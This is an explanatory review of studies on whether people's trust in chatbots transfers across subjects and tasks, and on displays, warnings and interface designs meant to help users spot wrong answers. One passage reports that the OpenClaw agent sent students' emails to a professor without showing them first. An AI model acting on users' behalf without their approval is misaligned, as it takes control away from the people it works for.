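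A chatbot's quality may vary between languages, even on the same subject. *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (2025), by the same three researchers as the three-task experiment, studied people writing persuasive texts with an AI assistant. "Choice independence" means that people's use of the assistant in one language does not depend on how well it worked in another. The researchers report violations of this principle, which can lead people to use an assistant too little in a language it handles well.

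They suggest that errors in Spanish may affect trust in English more than errors in Chinese would, because Spanish is more closely related to English. They also expect more transfer from a language in which the model has had little training text and performs very badly. There isn't much direct evidence for either idea yet, but the first would fit Soh and colleagues' finding about similar tasks.

### Showing that an assistant can do more

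A company can advertise how many things an assistant can do without giving users any experience of its accuracy. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested whether such advertising improves people's general opinion of the assistant. They showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI panel beside it. For some people the panel only summarised the post, while for others it also listed the post's topics and checked its facts. Half of each group also saw a short explanation of why the AI had produced its output.

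People who saw three functions recognised that the assistant could do more. They also rated it as slightly more intelligent, but this difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Neither the extra functions nor the explanation reliably affected trust in the assistant's ability, honesty or goodwill.

A small effect remains possible, because the estimates for intelligence and ability were both positive and Mao and colleagues planned for only enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect. They asked only about the assistant's work on this post, so the experiment tests whether a display of range improves people's overall impression, not whether it makes them trust the assistant on another subject.

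The results do show how ratings from the same person can make an effect look larger than it is. People who thought the assistant had more functions also tended to rate it as more intelligent. If that relationship were entirely causal, showing three functions should have raised perceived intelligence by about 0.23 on the study's standardised scale, but it rose by only 0.13. The gap could be chance, but it would also be expected if some people rate everything about an assistant highly. The same problem complicates the main result of the three-task experiment.

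### Different trust on different subjects

Several studies have found that people trust the same AI more for some purposes than for others. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can handle files and send messages. The students rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each of five tasks. Their average rating was 3.10 for writing and sending an email to a professor, and between 3.80 and 3.95 for each of the other four tasks, which were finding a deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission.

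The researchers conclude that trust depends on the task, not the agent. But trust was almost the same on four of the five tasks, which would also fit a general opinion of the agent with one exception, the email task. The students thought the agent had done this task less well than the others, and all 20 complained that it had sent the message without showing it to them first. Their low rating may therefore reflect the agent's failure to ask permission more than doubts about whether it could write a good email.

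Pochampally and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their results with those of Biswas and colleagues. People may carry over a general sense of how competent an agent is, while deciding separately for each task how much control to give it. Someone could believe that an agent writes excellent emails and still want to read each one before it goes out.

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults, which asked how far they trusted information from chatbots on six topics. The share who trusted it at least somewhat was 71% for public services, 70% for climate change, 69% for legal matters, 67% for health and 63% for elections, but only 38% for personal relationships. Each person was asked about only two of the topics, so the percentages compare groups that only partly overlap. But the researchers assigned the topics at random, and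 the difference for relationships is far too large to be chance.

On every topic, including relationships, people who used chatbots at least once a week had between 3.3 and 4.5 times the odds of trusting them. Good experience with everyday tasks could have raised their trust in general, but people who already trusted chatbots may have chosen to use them more. A survey taken at one time can't separate these two explanations.

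A smaller study, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), found higher trust for medicine. In it, 52 people read short paragraphs of general advice and gave 378 ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 4.15 for medicine, 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for information about AI systems. Each subject had its own paragraphs, so the medical ones may simply have been more convincing.

None of this is evidence against transfer. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot's answers have a 70% chance of being right on health and a 40% chance on relationships. She then uses it for cooking, where it does better than she expected, and her trust in it on cooking rises by 20 points. If 30% of that rise carries over to each of the other subjects, her trust will now be 76% on health and 46% on relationships. A survey would find the same 30-point gap before and after, even though her experience with cooking had raised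 both figures.

Similar levels of trust in a chatbot on two subjects don't show that trust has carried over from one to the other. Someone might trust it equally on cooking and health because she expects it to be equally good at both, and then learn more about its cooking answers without changing her trust in its health answers. Different levels of trust don't rule out transfer either. To test for transfer, researchers need to change someone's experience with the chatbot on one subject and see whether her trust in it on the other changes.

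### Titles, tone and citations

Researchers have tested whether trust carries over to other subjects far more directly when it comes from experience of a chatbot's accuracy than when it comes from titles, tone or citations. For example, the experiments with doctor and financial planner labels tested each label only in its own field.

Some experiments come closer to testing whether trust carries over between subjects. In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges seemed to make people warier of the system's unhedged answers too, but all the questions were about medicine. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, political agreement with a source affected how much participants trusted it on the unrelated task of classifying shapes, but they believed the sources were human.

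The maths and trivia experiment is a partial exception, because its wrong answers came with high stated confidence, which is an authority cue. People who learned that confident answers to one kind of question were wrong became more cautious about the other kind. But the experiment doesn't show whether confident answers on maths would raise trust on trivia if people never learned how accurate the maths answers were.

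Cues may affect trust differently from one subject to another. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) describes a comparison by Ploug and colleagues, which found that the factors that make people trust AI varied in importance between healthcare, finance and law. A medical title might therefore raise trust in answers about health much more than in answers about tax. In Todkar's study, people trusted paragraphs with phrases such as "experts recommend" or "millions of people" no more than those without, so a cue may have no effect even on its own subject.

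A direct and fairly simple test would give one group medical answers from a chatbot that calls itself "Dr." and another group the same answers from a chatbot with no title. Both groups would then ask their chatbot about tax law and receive identical answers, half of them wrong. If the first group trusted the tax answers more, the trust inspired by the title would have carried over. The wrong answers would show whether the title also led people to accept more mistakes.

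## How people guess what a chatbot will be good at

Someone who sees a chatbot solve a calculus problem has to guess what else it can do. She has years of practice making such guesses about people. A colleague who can do calculus can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill, but he may know nothing about medieval poetry. If she judges the chatbot the same way, she will extend her trust to arithmetic but not to poetry. This approach is reliable only if a chatbot's skills go together as a person's do.

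### Which questions people connect

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this kind of inference the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′), the probability a person assigns to a model answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

Researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements. The questions came from 79 tasks, 57 from MMLU and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, whose makers chose tasks because they were difficult for language models.

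For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. The researchers therefore used a program to look for pairs where it would, so their data overstate how often people generalise.

People's revisions followed a pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict whether a person would revise an estimate, and it reached an AUC of 0.81 on new pairs of questions. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60. Adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69, still below BERT's score, so people seem to connect questions by more than their subject. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would change people's estimate for metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their estimate for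 arithmetic.

Mistakes also had more influence than successes. On random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. One participant explained a revision by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small comparison of how well people predict the answers of models and of other people, using 585 pairs of questions on chemistry and logic. Participants knew that some answers came from AI and some from humans, but not which. Whether they expected a right answer or a wrong one, their predictions were correct more often for humans than for models. This fits the idea that people's sense of which questions go together works better for predicting people than for predicting models, but the human answers came from only 15 people.

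### Why a better model can mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues use an example of two chatbots to show how a more capable model can produce worse results. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first.

Suppose a user has ten questions of each kind. She sees the first chatbot fail at calculus, gives it only the arithmetic, and gets ten right answers. She sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, gives it all thirty questions, and gets twenty right answers and ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her, she does better with the less capable chatbot.

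To find out whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored eight of them. The score for one question is

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model gets the question right and 0 if it gets it wrong, b is a person's belief that it will get it right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A person who is willing to use a model only when at least 50% sure of its answer has an α of 1, and one who needs to be 99% sure has an α of 99. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them so that 1 is perfect. The table shows four of the models.

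| How sure the user must be | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models when users needed to be 50% or 90% sure, and the worst when they needed to be 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. This could happen because a model that answers more questions correctly makes people more confident in its answers generally, including the wrong ones.

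But the evidence for real models is thin. The gap of 0.013 between GPT-4 and Alpaca in the last column comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, for which BERT estimated people's beliefs. At a weight of 99, the score mostly reflects people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, which was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. The rescaling removes GPT-4's advantage of making fewer mistakes. People may have been slightly less prepared for each of GPT-4's mistakes, but this doesn't show that they would have been better off with Alpaca.

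### Hard for people, hard for AI

People judge each other's ability partly by the difficulty of the tasks they succeed or fail at. A student who fails an easy sum seems weaker than one who fails a hard sum. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people judge AI the same way, based on how difficult tasks are for humans. They call this human projection.

Their model has two parts. In the first, an agent has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. The second part describes how difficult people think a task is for AI:

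perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If a task has a difficulty of 2 for humans and 0 for AI, someone with a λ of 0.5 will treat its difficulty for AI as 1.

As a numerical example, suppose the chance of a correct answer is p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), a formula common in educational testing, where θ is ability and δ is the question's difficulty. A chatbot is equally likely to be strong (θ = 2) or weak (θ = 0). A user sees its answer to one question, which is either easy for humans (δ = −2) or hard for them (δ = 2), though either kind of question is equally difficult for the chatbot (δ = 0). She then estimates its chance of correctly answering another question, which has a difficulty of 0 for both humans and the chatbot. Before she sees any answer, her estimate is 69%.

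| What she sees | Estimate with no projection (λ = 0) | Estimate with complete projection (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a question that humans find hard | 74% | 81% |
| Right on a question that humans find easy | 74% | 70% |
| Wrong on a question that humans find hard | 57% | 64% |
| Wrong on a question that humans find easy | 57% | 55% |

With no projection, it doesn't matter which question she saw. With complete projection, a success on the hard question raises her estimate by 12 points, while a success on the easy one raises it by only 1.

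### What people expected of ChatGPT at maths

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the model with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. They measured each problem's human difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The adults got 67% right on average, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, got 82%. ChatGPT failed on roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so how hard people found a problem was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it.

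The researchers then paid 911 people for accurately predicting ChatGPT's success on some of these problems. On average, people expected it to get 80% right, which was nearly correct. Like Carl, who gave every answer a 70% chance of being right, they were well calibrated overall but wrong about particular kinds of question. They expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest.

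Another 222 people predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. For every 10 extra percentage points of human difficulty, estimates fell by 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. The smaller drop for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly projected human difficulty onto it, or that they thought of it as an unusually good mathematician. The second explanation has some support, because among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about human test-takers, estimates fell by 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

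People also learned from single answers as the model predicts. After seeing ChatGPT solve or fail at one problem, they revised their estimate for a different, hard problem. The results imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised this estimate by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on one of the easiest problems lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest.

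### Sixty rounds of practice

If people believe that ability is a single quantity, we would expect them to use AI for everything or for nothing. Once they decide that AI beats humans at hard problems, they would infer that it has more ability than humans and must also beat them at easy problems. This matches earlier research, reported in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), which found that people tend to make all-or-nothing judgements about whether a language model can do something.

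Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether practice corrects the mistake. In their study, humans solved 78% of the grade-school maths problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants gave each of 60 problems to a random human or the AI and saw whether their choice solved it. They then decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

For 59 people, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and displayed its answers as if someone were typing them. For another 58, it was a "black box" with no human features.

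| Final decision | Human-like AI | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems, humans for easy ones (best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Even after 60 rounds, a third of the people who used Morgan gave it the easy problems as well as the hard ones. By the end, people in the Morgan group still tended to rate the AI high on both kinds of problem or low on both, while the black-box group's estimates for hard and easy problems were uncorrelated. Making an AI seem human may therefore increase both people's trust in it and how much they carry their judgments of it from one task to another.

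Projection may not be the only reason for the error, because 60 rounds is not much experience for telling 78% from 66%. Someone who gave 15 easy problems to humans and 15 to the AI would have roughly a 30% chance of seeing the AI do at least as well. The error also had little effect on the number of problems solved. The best choice would solve 14.4 of the final 20 problems on average, compared with 13.2 for using the AI throughout and 10.1 for using humans throughout.

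The finding that the black-box description helped people make the best choice is less certain than the finding that it made them less likely to use AI for everything. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box group was less likely to use AI for everything but no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux thought many people had misjudged which problems humans found harder, so they labelled the two sets of problems by school level and recruited the 117 people above. The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but its effect remained after the researchers accounted for this.

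### Mistakes a person wouldn't make

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar reaction to a real chatbot, Dewey, on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a user's question with a set of prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest one. People have checked these answers, so Dewey's mistakes are usually good advice on a different question.

The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents five real exchanges, in which the first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. For one group, the useless answers were misunderstandings that a reasonable person might have made, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. The other group saw stranger ones, such as advice on baby food brands in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless.

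The strange mistakes lowered people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the understandable ones did, and lowered their trust 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who saw strange mistakes used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the others, though these were only about 6 and 15 people.

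Both groups judged the same chatbot, so they could not both have been right about its accuracy. But the experiment didn't test whether strange mistakes signal more mistakes to come. With some systems they might, and then people would be right to react more strongly to them.

An experiment with diagrams found little sign that people punish AI for failing at easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded.

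Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on the simplest diagrams and 25 after failures on the most complex ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error includes a difference of about 3 cents, as large as the effect of two extra failures, so the diagrams' complexity may still have a modest effect. People who had seen failures on simple diagrams did lower their general expectations of AI slightly more than people who had seen failures on complex ones.

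Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a tool that fails differently from a person if the pattern of failure is easy to see. In this study, the diagrams appeared in increasing or decreasing order of complexity, so participants could notice where the tool failed. A calculator is also unlike a person, but people know what it can do. Two odd answers gave Dewey's users no such pattern to learn.

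### Guessing what an AI would choose

When a question has no right answer, people also predict an AI's answer from their own. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans in January 2025 to make nine choices about money, such as how much to bet or give away. Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose for a human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10% of the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the averages for three of the choices.

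| | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

For all nine choices, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also projected their own tastes onto the AI. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average expected the AI to give about 3.5 more. Generous people also predicted more generosity from the AI in a version of the task they had not done themselves, so they weren't just repeating an earlier answer.

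In a later experiment, another 300 people predicted the choices of other humans. They projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their predictions were much more accurate because other people are more like them.

He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI made better predictions or projected less. Using a chatbot more often may not help much if users rarely find out what it would have chosen in their place. GPT-4o had to choose without reasoning first, so a chatbot in ordinary use might choose differently.

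### Whether the mismatch has lasted

The experiments above used models that are now old. Current models would probably solve nearly all of the 414 school problems, getting the hard ones right about as often as the easy ones. People who still expected AI to do worse on the hard problems would trust it too little on those.

What is difficult for newer models can still differ from what is difficult for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of how hard students would find a question differed systematically from the real difficulty, and that larger models weren't reliably better. The models agreed more with one another than with the students. But the study tested models' judgements about students, and a model can misjudge what students find hard while answering every question correctly.

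Researchers call this uneven ability jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. It cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that more reasoning steps sometimes lower accuracy and that performance can collapse as problems become more complex. Good performance on short problems may therefore be a poor guide to performance on long ones in the same subject.

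The AA-Omniscience test compares models' reliability by subject. When Jackson and colleagues published it in November 2025, no model led in all six of its fields. Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science and mathematics. Newer models have since replaced these, so the ranking should not be used to choose a model now.

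### How strongly scores go together

Changes in ranking between subjects may make models look more specialised than they are. When the leading models have similar scores, small differences can change which comes first. The correlation between scores in different subjects, across many models, is a better measure of specialisation.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, calculated the correlations between models' scores on twelve tests, using Artificial Analysis' results in July 2026. The tests included scientific knowledge, coding, following instructions and simulated paid professional work. The data covered 96 models or versions of a model set to different levels of effort. Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.79. For the four tests of professional work and similar practical tasks, a model's average score on the other eleven tests predicted 77% of the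 variation in its score.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found that a single number for each model predicts its scores well. But it also cites an analysis that found a second pattern, in which some models are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. This pattern was named "Claudiness" because it was common in Anthropic's Claude models.

Part of the correlation exists because newer models tend to be better at everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' general ability. Among models of the same age, the correlation between two tests should therefore be lower. If each test has the same correlation d with release date, then

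correlation among models of the same age = (r − d²) / (1 − d²)

With r = 0.79 and a made-up d of 0.65, the result is 0.64. Zhu's own adjustment for release date also weakened the general pattern, but the margin of error includes zero change.

### What a correlation doesn't tell Carl

A correlation of 0.79 across models means that a chatbot that does better than others at history will probably do better than them at tax law too. Carl can't conclude from this that his chatbot will be almost as good at tax law as it is at history, because all the chatbots could still be much worse at tax law.

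The correlation formula for human advisers treats these two things separately. Suppose chatbots get 85% of Carl's kind of history question right on average, and his chatbot has a long record of getting 90% right. Suppose also that chatbots' scores vary as widely in tax law as in history. The table shows what he should expect on tax law.

| | Correlation of 0.79 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
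| Chatbots average 85% on tax law | 89% | 86% |
| Chatbots average 55% on tax law | 59% | 56% |

Chatbots' average level on tax law changes the estimate by 30 points, while the correlation between history and tax law changes it by only 3. The correlation matters more for a chatbot that is far above or below average at history, but most leading models are close together. Knowing how well two chatbots answer history questions can help Carl choose between them for his tax return, but to decide whether to rely on either, he needs to know how good chatbots are at tax law.

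Test scores don't readily show how much a model's ability varies by subject. If a model scores 80% on one test and 40% on another, the second test may have harder questions. To compare performance across subjects, researchers would need questions in each subject that are as difficult as the ones users ask.

The correlations suggest that people in the three-task experiment, who carried over about 3 of every 10 points of trust from one task to the next, were not carrying over too much. If scores on everyday tasks are as closely related as scores on Zhu's tests, and vary as widely on one task as on another, someone who didn't know which model they were using could justify carrying over up to about 8 points in 10. Someone who knew the model's age could justify closer to 6, using the made-up numbers above. Both figures assume a long record of answers on the first task, and a record of only ten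 would justify carrying over less.

How a chatbot's mistakes are spread within a subject also matters. Imagine two chatbots that each get 80% of tax questions right. The first gets only inheritance questions wrong, but it gets all of them wrong, and they make up a fifth of the total. The second makes its mistakes at random. A user could discover the first chatbot's weakness by asking a single question about inheritance, and could safely apply that judgment to its other inheritance answers. With the second, a right answer to one question doesn't help predict whether the next will be right, however similar the questions look, so the user would have to treat each answer as having an 80% chance of being right.

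## What helps people tell correct answers from wrong ones

A user who knows that a chatbot gets 80% of tax questions right still has to work out which answers are wrong. She can check them against other sources, and companies and teachers can try to help by displaying the model's confidence, adding warnings or training people. These measures need to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because people who only become more sceptical will reject more of both.

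### How often people check answers

For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. Conversation records suggest that people check much less than this, since users questioned only 28.7% of the checkable answers that Biswas and Lin studied.

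The survey counts people, while the conversation study counts answers. Someone who checks one in twenty answers, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of checking at least one of the next 60, so she could truthfully say that she verifies answers some of the time.

The two studies also cover different kinds of checking. People in the survey most often looked for more information online, reviewed the chatbot's sources or read what others had written. They seldom asked the chatbot how confident it was. The conversation records contain only what users typed to the chatbot, so someone who looked an answer up and found it correct counts as having accepted it. Some users who disputed an answer may not have checked anything, because they already knew it was wrong. Survey respondents may also overstate how careful they are.

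Users questioned answers much more often in some conversations than in others, which averages don't show. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned 70% or more of those answers.

### Confidence labels and source icons

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested whether a display beside a chatbot's answer helps people tell if the answer is correct. They showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions of the answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

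Some people saw only the answer, and the others saw one of five indicators with it:

- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons with wording that suggested high or low confidence

People rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again. The first two rows of the table give the difference, in standard deviations, between ratings after right and wrong answers. The other rows give the share of variation in trust that each factor explains after accounting for the other factors.

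| | Before people knew | After people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, right minus wrong answers | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| Overall impression, right minus wrong answers | 0.12 | 2.40 |
| Variation in trust: kind of indicator | 0.3% | not significant |
| Variation in trust: answer right or wrong | 0.2% | 48.5% |
| Variation in trust: subject | 1.1% | 0.5% |

If ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers, a difference of d standard deviations corresponds to

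AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For trust, the AUC was therefore about 0.52 before people knew whether the answer was right, barely above chance, and 0.91 afterwards.

The indicators made little difference. Before the correct answer appeared, people trusted the chatbot slightly more with a confidence label or source icons than with a percentage, by about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Warren and colleagues report significant differences between some kinds of indicator, but none between an indicator and no indicator. People trusted the medical answers least, whichever display they saw.

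The confidence level displayed with an answer affected people's accuracy ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated answers marked as high confidence 0.15 points above those marked as low confidence, and right answers 0.16 points above wrong ones. The display raised ratings of wrong answers about as much as ratings of right ones.

The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to accuracy, so the display could not have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. A rough estimate of the effect of an accurate display is still possible. If it showed high confidence on every right answer and low confidence on every wrong one, and the effects of correctness and displayed confidence simply added up, the difference in ratings would be about 0.31 points and the AUC would rise from 0.55 to about 0.59. That gain is small, but these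 people saw the display only once. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment with maths and trivia, people who saw reliable confidence percentages on many answers and learned whether each answer was correct eventually judged the AI correctly 92% of the time.

Learning that the answer was wrong lowered trust by 1.42 points on average, and learning that it was right raised trust by 0.45. Averaged across right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors do more damage than hesitant right answers, and that displays should lean towards caution. But whether the answer was right affected trust about twelve times as much as the confidence shown, and trust may have fallen further after high confidence partly because it started higher. A cautious display could also lead people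 to reject right answers, which the experiment didn't measure.

Participants saw screenshots and could not open the sources, so the icons worked only as an authority cue. Participants also did not have to act on the answers. Four of the six researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, when they did the research. The European Union helped fund the work.

People may also misread a confidence display. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. That user would have little reason to check an answer marked 85%, although about one in seven such answers would be wrong even if the percentages were accurate.

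### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting can show which part of an answer needs checking. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) tested it with 120 people who used a search tool based on GPT-3 to compare cars by the ratio of luggage space to length. Some saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Others saw both these red measurements and more probable ones in green, and a control group saw plain text.

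On two routine comparisons, all groups did well. On a third, where the tool's first reply often contained a mistake, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours.

People who saw highlights checked further mainly when the answer was wrong. Among people with highlights who asked for the whole comparison in their first query, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did when it was wrong. Without highlights, 2 of 19 did so in each case. The highlights therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but required an extra query or two.

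However, the conditions were unusually favourable. The highlighted numbers were more likely to be wrong, and the researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first in the third comparison. A user who repeats a question to an ordinary chatbot may get the same wrong answer.

Highlights worked less well on logical arguments. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and then answered again. They earned a small bonus for right answers. One group saw improbable words highlighted in the advice, another saw a disclaimer, and a third saw the reasoning without the final answer.

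The table covers cases where people's first answers differed from the advice. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards it.

| | Logic: right advice followed | Logic: wrong advice rejected | Logic: AUC | Jars: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
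| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% | 0.61 | 0.50 |

On the logic questions, highlighting helped people reject wrong advice but also seems to have made them reject more correct advice, so their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. With highlighting, people also took longer and rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

The two experiments probably differ in what a low probability means. A low probability for a number in a car's measurements likely reflects uncertainty about the fact, while a low probability for a word in an argument may only mean that there were several good ways to phrase the sentence.

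Highlighting can also raise trust. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people rated a model as more trustworthy, and its accuracy as easier to assess, when the interface coloured every phrase by its factuality score. These ratings don't show that people caught more errors.

### Disclaimers and warnings

Of the three remedies Bo and colleagues tested, only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed, and it did so only on the logic questions, where the ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62. The disclaimer began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", and added little time. People who saw it also gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice.

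The same disclaimer appeared on every answer, so it could not show people which ones were wrong. If it helped them tell correct answers from wrong ones, it must have done so by making them read more carefully. But the improvement appeared in one of many comparisons, only just reached statistical significance, and did not recur with the jars. Each person saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it, as they do with alarms that go off too often. Todkar, who found disclaimers ineffective, did not measure whether people had read them.

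Telling people to be sceptical can backfire. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging people to distrust the AI tended to lower their performance rather than improve it. The AI was not a chatbot, so people had no explanation to examine.

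Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with a language model that tried to change their political views. Some first read a more specific warning that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's beliefs by 48% without significantly lowering their trust in AI generally.

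This shows that a warning can change how people respond to one use of AI without making them suspicious of other uses. It doesn't show that the warning helped people tell true claims from false ones. If it made them discount every argument equally, they would also have learned less from the accurate ones.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface to make people stop and think before they accept an AI's answer. For example, the interface might make them commit to their own answer first or delay the AI's reply. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses serve the same purpose.

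According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But three versions of it failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the cognitive forcing designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

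Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment can't measure how much answering first helps. Answering first isn't enough, though, because people given plain advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice on logic questions. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments also answered first, and the AI still persuaded many of them to abandon right answers.

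Leaving out the final answer made people work it out from the AI's reasoning. On the logic questions, they rejected more wrong advice, but the improvement in the overall ratio was not significant. On the jar problems, they had to finish a calculation themselves, and many ignored good advice instead of doing so. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the full answer.

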